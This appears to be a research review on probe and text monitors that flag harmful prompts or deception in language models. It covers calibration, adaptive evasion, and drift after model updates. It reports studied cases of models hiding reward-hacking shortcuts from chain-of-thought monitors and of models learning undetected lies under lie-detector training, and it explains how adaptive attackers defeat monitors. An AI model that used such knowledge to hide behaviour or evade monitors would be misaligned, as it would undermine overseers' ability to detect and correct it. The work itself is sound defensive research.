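The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless single questions about security, and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. Its overall false positive rate therefore depends on how much of its traffic is about security, as in the earlier example of a product sold to security firms.

The extra false alarms may arise partly because probes rely on superficial features. In *False Sense of Security* (2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes for malicious inputs had learned to recognize trigger words and the form of instructions. Simple counts of short word sequences did about as well as the probes. A harmless security question can contain many of the same words as an attack, so these probes may flag it.

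Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how thresholds set on tidy example prompts perform on real chats. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a simple text baseline, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user requests.

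A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

The next table gives the results for an ordinary linear probe. The last two columns show the average TPR over twelve families of published jailbreaks.

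| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With a threshold set on real chats, the probe's FPR was close to or below the target, but it caught far fewer attacks. Much of the high TPR with the Dolly threshold therefore came from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

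Sampling error from the small calibration set (200 prompts) doesn't explain most of these results. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone should rarely push the FPR above about 9%. They also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

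A likelier cause is that Dolly prompts were also among the harmless examples used to build MTK and train the linear probe. No prompt was used for both training and calibration, but prompts from a familiar source got lower scores than real chats, which made the threshold too low. A team should therefore take its calibration prompts from the traffic it expects, even if it has unused examples from the training source.

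**New versions of the same tasks.** A smaller change can also cause many false alarms. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a text monitor meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. It flags an email agent's reply if the reply closely resembles a record the agent has retrieved. For each of two models, Xiao set a threshold using 192 legitimate replies, none of which triggered an alarm. The new test kept the same four kinds of task, such as acknowledging a message or quoting a record, but changed the request templates and record formats. The monitor falsely flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%).

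The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If the replies had been independent, zero alarms would have put the true FPR below 1.6% with 95% confidence. Counting templates as the independent units raises that limit to 11.7%. Uncertainty in the threshold could therefore explain the first model's result, but the second model's result is much too high for that.

The FPR also depends on the mix of tasks. At its default threshold, the monitor flagged none of the second model's 48 ordinary acknowledgments but all 48 of its replies to requests for a quotation. Users had asked for the quotations, so the resemblance didn't indicate an attack. Xiao's test included the four kinds of task in equal numbers, so an office where people rarely ask for quotations or reuse templates would see far fewer false alarms.

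### Attackers who respond to the monitor

Ordinary users can lower a monitor's accuracy by writing in a new language or sending longer prompts, but only attackers choose their inputs in response to the monitor. Their later attempts depend on which earlier ones raised an alarm, so past and future cases are not exchangeable, and a guarantee based on past cases does not cover future ones.

Suppose a monitor catches 97% of the attacks in a test set. If attackers keep sending the same mixture, it will still catch about 97%. But if they send only attacks like the 3% it missed, its TPR falls to zero, even though the monitor and its false alarm rate haven't changed.

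Adaptive pressure lowers detection, often far below the rate on a fixed set of attacks.

A fixed test uses attacks collected in advance, whereas an adaptive test lets the attacker learn about the monitor and revise their attempts.

| Test | What a good score supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | The monitor catches these attacks at this threshold | Whether it catches attacks chosen to avoid it |
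| Adaptive test | Attackers with similar skill, access and time would probably struggle too | Whether a better or more persistent attacker would succeed |

Fixed sets are useful for comparing two monitors or checking that an update hasn't broken an existing defence. A poor score on a fixed set is also strong evidence against a monitor, since anyone can copy a published attack.

A large fixed test set can give false confidence. The Gemini study had about 17,000 test prompts with known jailbreaks, so the sampling error on the selected probe's 2.4% miss rate is about 0.1 percentage points. But the researchers made these prompts by applying a list of jailbreaks to a much smaller collection of harmful requests, so that sampling error doesn't account for jailbreaks that people have yet to invent. The same probe missed 42.5% of the new rewordings.

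The rewordings that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming" are closer to a fixed set. They first gave an attacking model feedback over several rounds, but dropped the feedback when it brought no improvement. They tuned the attacking model's instructions, but the model wrote each final prompt without learning whether the monitor had flagged earlier ones. The feedback's failure to help this attacker is not evidence that the monitor would resist a better one. The researchers say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

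Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks and attackers who didn't adapt, but still found large gaps. With thresholds set on real chats, MTK on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.918 for one attack family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the 5% budget. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family at an FPR of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores bunched just below the threshold. At a 1% budget, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average for any model.

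Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector can weaken it against other attacks. When the researchers added examples resembling the missed family to MTK's stored malicious prompts, its TPR on that family rose from 0.2% to 100% for Llama-3, but its average TPR on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. For Mistral, the same change didn't improve detection of the target family, and it lowered the average on the other families from 47% to about 10%. A team that patches a monitor after an attack therefore needs to recalibrate its threshold and rerun the whole fixed set.

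Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates misuse coverage and adversarial robustness separately. This is sensible because a single average over both would depend on how many prompts of each kind the testers included.

### Training pressure on a monitored signal

Training can produce a similar effect without any attacker. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor finds signs of bad behavior, training can reduce the number of alarms by removing either the behavior or only its signs.

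Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report an accidental example from Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks was applied to a model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to such shortcuts, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

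Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would flag 10% fewer shortcuts even though the model took more, and its TPR would fall from 89% to 64%.

Such accidents have happened at more than one company. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward calculation. This is a reason to retest any monitor that reads the reasoning, though exposure alone doesn't show that the reasoning became less informative.

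OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reports that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the amount of optimization is low. But it is hard to detect when further training has started to hide the behavior the monitor is meant to catch, because the monitor's own alarm rate doesn't show this.

**Using a lie detector only to label data.** Developers can reduce the pressure by keeping the monitor out of the reward. Cundy and Gleave proposed one such method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). In preference learning, a labeller chooses the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to get high predicted rewards. Their method uses a lie detector to decide which responses need an expensive, trustworthy labeller.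 A cheaper labeller, who may believe a convincing lie, labels the rest.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Their detector was a linear probe on the middle layer. They simulated the cheap labeller as choosing an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and the trusted labeller as choosing a detected lie only about 12% of the time.

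The detector's TPR was set to 99% on the training data. After training, 34% of responses from a model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies, compared with 14% for the largest model. This trend is encouraging, but the TPR did not stay at 99%. The detector missed at least 14% of the largest model's lies, and more if some of the model's responses were not lies, so its TPR was at most 86%. For the smallest model, it was at most 66%.

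A likely reason for this fall is that the labels still rewarded any lie the detector missed, so training made such lies more common. Changes in the trained model's activations don't explain it, because Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the new responses with the original model, and refitting the probe to the trained model's activations gave similar rates of undetected deception. Keeping a monitor out of the reward reduces but doesn't eliminate the pressure to evade it. The method also penalises large departures from the original model's outputs, which limits how far training can move towards undetected lies.

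The detector also had to suit the training data. The next table shows the share of honest responses it wrongly flagged at a true positive rate of 90%, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. All the responses came from DolusChat, the collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions.

| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Another dataset (MASK or simple true and false facts) | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

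The researchers adjusted each detector's threshold to reach the same TPR, so the detectors trained on other data caught as much deception but raised more false alarms. With the Qwen model, about half of all honest responses would go to the expensive labeller, which defeats the purpose of the method. Setting the thresholds also required labelled lies from the new task, which a team training on other data may not have.

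A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text from other models and then classified the 8-billion-parameter model's own responses. At settings with a high true positive rate, it flagged more than half of the honest responses. Training the detector on the model's own responses reduced the problem.

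## What happens to a frozen monitor when the model is updated

A monitor's input shifts when users or attackers write different text. It can also shift when a company releases a new version of the model, so a probe may give the same prompt a different score after the update.

Text monitors depend less on the model. One that reads only prompts, as Llama Guard can, gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it. One that reads responses can score a new version's output, but the new version may word its refusals differently, write longer answers or make different mistakes. Developers also update text monitors. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard out of their main tests because its list of harm categories had changed between releases.

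A probe relies on what each position in one model's activations represents, and nothing makes two separately trained models use the same position for the same thing. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length. The probes did no better than chance.

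An update usually starts from the old weights, so much of the old arrangement survives. If z(x) stands for a prompt's old activations and z′(x) for its new ones, the prompt's score changes by

w · (z′(x) − z(x)).

The probe's score changes only when the activations move along its weight vector w, so they can move a long way at right angles to w without affecting it. If the activations for all prompts move by about the same amount along w, every score shifts by about the same amount, as in the earlier worked example. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts move by different amounts along w, the ranking of the prompts can change too.

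### Ranking after quantization and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them on the same held-out prompts after 12 kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on (an adapter) without changing the original weights. Duan trained three adapters, for general instructions, safe refusals and removing personal data from text, and tested each both as an add-on and merged into the weights, which made six updates. The seventh, QLoRA, trained the safe-refusal adapter on top of a 4-bit model.

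Duan trained the probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and prompts that a model should refuse. For each of these four targets, Duan trained probes at six layers, using five random subsets of the training data per layer. Three quantization methods were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
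|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two other weight-only methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the company serves the model. Duan considers QLoRA the riskiest update. But the QLoRA results all come from the safety data, while the LoRA results are averaged over three datasets, so the data may explain part of the gap between them.

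These percentages are less precise than they look given the number of cells. The 2,520 cells come from only 21 combinations of model and update, and the five probes in each group share most of their training prompts. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is far too large to be explained by this imprecision, but another team's fine-tune could easily do more or less damage than the ones tested here.

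The targets also differed a lot:

| Target | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompts to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantization was involved in a third of the cells in each row but caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, the private-data probes therefore had a large drop in 82% to 86% of cells, and the refusal probes had one in 8% to 12% of cells.

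Duan suggests that private data is a narrow, surface-level property that fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model on text with personal data. The private-data probes started with the lowest AUROC, so a smaller drop took them below 0.70.

The refusal result is limited evidence that a frozen monitor can keep predicting a model's behavior after an update. Its labels come from XSTest, which pairs safe prompts containing alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") with unsafe ones. The labels mark which prompts a model should refuse, so they stay correct even if an update changes which prompts it does refuse. If a monitor predicts actual refusals, the same update could make its labels wrong.

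The order of the targets may not hold elsewhere either. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data and also tested probes on XSTest. Shire and Kim report that the AUROC of their ordinary probes, averaged over layers, fell by 0.051 to 0.097 after LoRA. Duan's median drop on XSTest was 0.005 over all updates.

### A signal that moved

Fine-tuning could damage a probe by erasing the information it used or by moving that information to a different direction in the activations. To find out which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations for 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update cuts a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe that reaches 0.948 has recovered 98% of the loss. New probes could not have found information that the update had erased, so the information was still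 there, but the old weight vector no longer pointed towards it.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how far such a direction moves. Tsatsos compared four base models, which have only learned to continue text, with two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text written by its larger model R1. In every model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average activations of safe prompts to those of unsafe prompts. In the successors, it had rotated by 17° to 35° from the base model's direction.

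A rotation of that size costs less than one might expect. Suppose the two classes form round, normally distributed clouds of equal spread, and a probe trained on the new model would have an AUROC of A. An old probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the classes, so its AUROC is

Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(A)).

With A = 0.93, this gives 0.90 at 30°, 0.77 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°. On XSTest, the transferred probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 relative to the base model. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the rotation caused by training wasn't specific to the safety signal.

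Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often makes a signal easier to read. Probes that Tsatsos trained on a successor beat the base model's probe in all eight cases. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares base and chat models at seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and reports that probes that read truth have 13% to 40% lower error on the chat models.

Successful retraining doesn't show that the old signal survived unchanged, because a new probe may use a different signal to predict the same label. Duan's labels describe the prompt, which a model still has to process after any update, so information about it is unlikely to disappear. A signal of deceptive intent might be less durable, and the 42 cells don't test that.

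A signal can also remain readable in a model's activations while the behavior it once predicted changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, but retrained probes showed no clear change in how well they could read that information from the activations. A monitor that used this signal to predict correct answers would have become overconfident.

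### Alarms after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim froze both the probe and its threshold, which they set at a false positive rate of 1%. They tested 16 pairs of published models and repeated two of the pairs on a second prompt collection, which gave 18 cells. To average out luck in setting the threshold, they redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times.

They say a monitor "fails closed" if an update at least doubles its FPR, and "fails open" if the update cuts its FPR to half or less. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open, and seven stayed between these limits. The table shows eight of these cells.

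| Update | Prompts | FPR after ÷ before | TPR | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |
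| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |

The first row is the earlier example, in which the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Its ratio is 17.4 rather than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the separate splits. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 cells.

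A monitor that fails closed still catches harmful prompts, but it also flags many more harmless ones. The TPR went up in all ten of these cells. After the first update in the table, an operator with 100,000 harmless requests a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms a day to 15,000, and would probably notice on the first day.

Failing open is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. After the update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, the same operator would see roughly 55 false alarms a day and nobody would complain, even though the share of harmful prompts the monitor missed had risen from 26% to 63%. This was the only such case among the 18, and that release also changed how the model handles word positions and long inputs, so we can't infer from it how often updates have this effect.

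A stable false positive rate on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a stable rate on another. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, a frozen probe's false positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before on XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming.

### Base models and chat models

Shire and Kim ran their tests in two phases. The first phase tested updates to base models, and the monitor failed closed in eight of nine cells. The second tested almost entirely updates to models that had already had some post-training, and the monitor failed in three of nine cells, twice closed and once open. These results suggest but don't establish that the first step from base model to assistant causes most of the failures and that later updates are fairly safe.

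The phases differ in too many other ways to support this. In the first phase, the researchers gave the models prompts without a chat format, averaged the activations over all tokens, and mostly used Aegis 2.0. In the second, they used each chat model's own format, averaged over the user's words only, and used only WildGuardMix.

Where the probe reads can change the result completely. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted input. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then failed open instead of closed. (These probes also used newly selected layers and settings, so the reading position may not be the only cause.)

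Updates to a model that has already been post-trained may affect a frozen monitor less than the first stage of post-training does. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case*, an anonymous 2026 submission, tested probes on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and found that updates to an already post-trained model moved a frozen threshold less than updates to the base model. They also describe *Fighting the drift*, another anonymous submission, which found that most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared after the first stage of post-training.

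A more controlled experiment shows that the training data matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on either general instructions or examples of safe and unsafe answers, for the same number of steps. On a logarithmic scale, the safety data pushed the false positive rate (FPR) 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target as the general data did. After only 25 steps, the FPR at the worst layer was about 21% with the safety data and 1.6% with the general data. Training for longer did not make this worse.

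The formula for the change in score helps explain the difference. At the probe's layer, the average harmless prompt moved by 51 units after 25 steps of safety training and by 29 after general training (a unit is one standard deviation of an activation). Both movements were almost at right angles to the probe's weight vector, with cosines of 0.041 and −0.001. However, safety training still moved the average harmless prompt about 2.1 units towards the harmful side (51 × 0.041), while general training moved it almost zero units along the vector (29 × −0.001). Safety training may therefore make a probe score harmless prompts as more harmful, though each result comes from a single training run.

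### Two studies that seem to disagree

Duan calls a probe stale if its AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more or is now below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells meets this definition, although 11 of them had failed closed or open. Duan, however, found large drops in nearly half of the fine-tuning cells.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Duan measured ranking and did not report the FPR at a frozen threshold, so a cell with good ranking, including a quantized one, could have had a badly misplaced threshold. Quantization did move thresholds in Doula and Mühlhäuser's audit of conformal guarantees. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured both ranking and accuracy at the old threshold on six models whose refusals they had deliberately trained away. A frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.995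 in 72 cells, but its accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or less in 49 of them.

The choice of measure doesn't explain why AUROC itself fell so much more in Duan's tests. The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter:

- Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106.
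- Duan's probes had at most about 600 training prompts and read only the last token. Shire and Kim's had 3,200 and averaged over many tokens.
- Nearly half of Duan's large drops came from private data, which Shire and Kim did not test.
- Duan made the fine-tunes for the study, while Shire and Kim's main tests used models that developers had released.

The last difference can't be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes cut AUROC by a median of only 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim say they can't account for the gap.

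If only the operating point has moved, an operator can bring the FPR back to its target by setting a new threshold. But if the ranking has got worse, no threshold on the old score can restore the old combination of FPR and TPR.

### Larger models

Duan's models have 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim's have at most 9 billion. The models that companies deploy widely are often much larger.

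The ranking results seem to hold for somewhat larger models. Tsatsos tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and AUROC was about as stable at that size as at 7 billion. The alarms were less stable, because at their default threshold the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) includes Llama-3.3-70B, and reports that frozen probes for true statements kept their accuracy after fine-tuning on unrelated material. However, overall accuracy is weak evidence that a threshold meant to flag only 1% of harmless cases would still do so.

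The arithmetic of a shifted score doesn't depend on a model's size, so thresholds will probably move in larger models too. But we can't use the existing results to predict the FPR after an update to a model a hundred times larger than Mistral 7B, because even at 7 billion parameters, one Mistral update multiplied the FPR by 17 and another divided it by 18. If a company replaces its model with one from a new training run, the old probe will probably do no better than Bakker and Louizos's probes did between Llama and Mistral.

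## Detecting and repairing drift without new labels

After a model update, an operator can measure a probe's new false-positive rate (FPR) and correct its threshold without labelling anything new. This takes two collections from before the update, one of harmless prompts and one of labelled harmful prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold, protected from tampering, together with their scores.
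2. After every change to the model, run these prompts through the new version and score them with the old probe.
3. Estimate the share of them that now reaches the threshold.
4. If that share has moved, choose a new threshold from the new scores.
5. Test detection at the new threshold on labelled harmful cases that nobody used for training.

The procedure works for changes to the model but not for changes in traffic, because an unchanged model gives the stored prompts the same scores no matter what users now send. If the traffic has changed, the operator needs examples of the new traffic that somebody has confirmed are harmless.

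### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Shire and Kim propose an estimated-rate check that uses the mean and spread of all the scores. The more obvious method is to count how many stored prompts reach the old threshold, but that count is noisy because only about ten of 1,000 prompts reach it when the target is 1%.

Let the stored prompts' scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the scores are roughly normal, the share that reaches a threshold T is 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ), the formula for a shifted score from the first section. The ratio of the new share to the old one is therefore

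G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check flags an update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, which are also the limits for failing closed and failing open.

Suppose the threshold is 2.33 and an update moves the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. Before the update, the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gave an FPR of 1%. After the update, it is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.525 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an FPR of about 6.4%. G is about 6.4, so the check flags the update. The higher mean alone would have raised the FPR to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would have raised it to 2.6%.

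The spread matters in real updates too. In 63 cells from the second phase of their tests, Shire and Kim compared the actual change in FPR with the change calculated from the new mean and spread. The two agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cells, compared with 73% when they used only the mean. Among the 22 cells where the FPR had clearly moved, they agreed in 77% using both and 41% using only the mean.

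If scores are normally distributed, estimating the false positive rate (FPR) from the mean and spread of 1,000 scores gives a standard error of about 16% of the FPR, compared with 32% for counting the scores above the threshold. But the estimate can be wrong when the upper tail isn't normal.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning that the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

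| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Other cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for changed scores | 97% | 54% |
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |

The estimated-rate check and the simple count did about equally well, so an operator who distrusts the normal approximation can use the count instead. The general test (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) responds to any difference between the old and new score distributions, even among scores so far below the threshold that the difference affects no alarms, so it flagged nearly half of the undamaged cells.

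Damaged cells made up two thirds of this sample. If only one update in ten did damage, about half of the estimated-rate check's flags would be false, compared with about four in five for the general test. A false flag from the estimated-rate check does little harm, because the operator only resets a threshold that was nearly right.

Comparing the two models' activations directly is less useful. A common similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by rotation and scaling. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet the probe's false positive rate tripled.

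### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator applies the original rule to the stored prompts' new scores. In the nine cells of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The reset also worked for a small neural-network probe. These tests didn't include the one update that had failed open, which was in the second phase.

Those averages are over many random splits of the prompts, whereas an operator resets the threshold once. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a simple rule for how many harmless cases this takes. When the target rate p is small, a measured rate from n cases has a standard error of about √(p/n). Setting two standard errors equal to a tolerated relative error r gives

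n ≈ 4 / (r²p).

| Target FPR | Cases for ±50% | Cases for ±25% | Cases for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, the relative error is about ±63%, so the true FPR after a reset could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.6%. An operator who needs a certified limit can apply the order-statistic rule to the new scores instead.

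Berlin, who works at Cisco, refits the whole relation between score and FPR at each release of a security detector, so that a given published score always corresponds to the same FPR (for example, 0.3 to 1% and 0.5 to 0.1%). Separate teams can then keep their own thresholds for blocking and for alerts. In a test on credit-card fraud, FPRs on new data were within a relative 2.3% of their targets, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. Berlin had almost 60,000 harmless transactions for calibration. The test used only one fraud detector, so it doesn't measure how well the method works across releases.

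A reset restores the FPR but not necessarily the true-positive rate (TPR). Even with the reset, Mistral-7B v0.1's update from base to chat model lowered the TPR from 40% to 35% on Aegis 2.0 and from 71% to 63% on WildGuardMix. AUROC barely changed, so even a tiny change in ranking can lower the TPR by several points at a strict threshold. In the other seven cells, the TPR after the reset was close to its old value or higher.

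The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic the monitor will run on. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case*, the anonymous submission described earlier, found that a reset on harmless inputs from a different population left the FPR off target.

### Repairs that depend on the mix of traffic

An operator without stored prompts might use live traffic to set a new threshold that flags the same share of requests as the old one, such as the top-scoring 1.4%. In Shire and Kim's tests, this gave a false positive rate between 0.98% and 1.09% when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

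The method fails if the share of harmful traffic changes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and the monitor flags 4 of them along with 10 harmless ones. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the same threshold should flag about 20 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. But the method still flags only the 14 highest-scoring requests, so the threshold rises as attacks become more common. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the false positive rate fell to between 0.12% and 0.31%, and the true positive rate on Aegis 2.0 fell to about 22%.

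Restandardizing changes the probe's inputs but not its weights or threshold. After an update, the operator runs the new model to recompute the means and standard deviations the probe uses to rescale activations. On the original training prompts, half of them harmful, this gave a false positive rate between 1.01% and 1.71%.

Restandardizing the probe on live traffic with 1% harmful prompts gave an FPR between 4.7% and 24%, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells. This happens because the mix of prompts differs from training. In the half-harmful training set, the average activation is midway between the two classes, so harmless prompts score below average. In live traffic, the average is nearly the harmless average, so recentring on it moves harmless prompts up towards the threshold, even if the update changed nothing. A set of only harmless prompts has the same problem,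 so the trusted prompts that work well for resetting a threshold are unsuitable for restandardizing a probe.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

If an update has damaged the ranking, moving the threshold won't restore it. Duan tried to recover the ranking by mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each prompt's new activations, z′(x), close to its old ones, z(x). The frozen probe then scores Az′(x). The operator therefore needs either the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

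Duan tested this on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair. The mapping succeeded in all of the other 111, where Duan defined success as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC back above 0.70. It often did much better than that. For private data, the most fragile target, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Fitting the mapping on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probe much worse, so the recovery depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

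Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their own updates and fine-tunes: ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix, and a map limited to rotations and reflections. AUROC stayed high with both, although it had hardly fallen without them. But the FPR at the old threshold was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with rotations and reflections.

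These results are compatible because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a map recovers the old scores perfectly except that it makes each one 10% smaller. The prompts keep the same order, so the AUROC is fully restored. In the earlier example, with harmless scores averaging 0, harmful scores averaging 3 and a threshold of 2.33, the FPR would still fall from 1% to 0.5% and the TPR from 75% to 66%. The repair would be a complete success by Duan's measure, even though Shire and Kim's would show the FPR at half its target.

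Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions towards their average, which would have this kind of effect. Shire and Kim tested that explanation and got mixed results. Whatever the cause, an operator who maps the activations should then reset the threshold using the mapped scores of the stored harmless prompts. If the ranking is intact, it is simpler to reset the threshold without mapping the activations.

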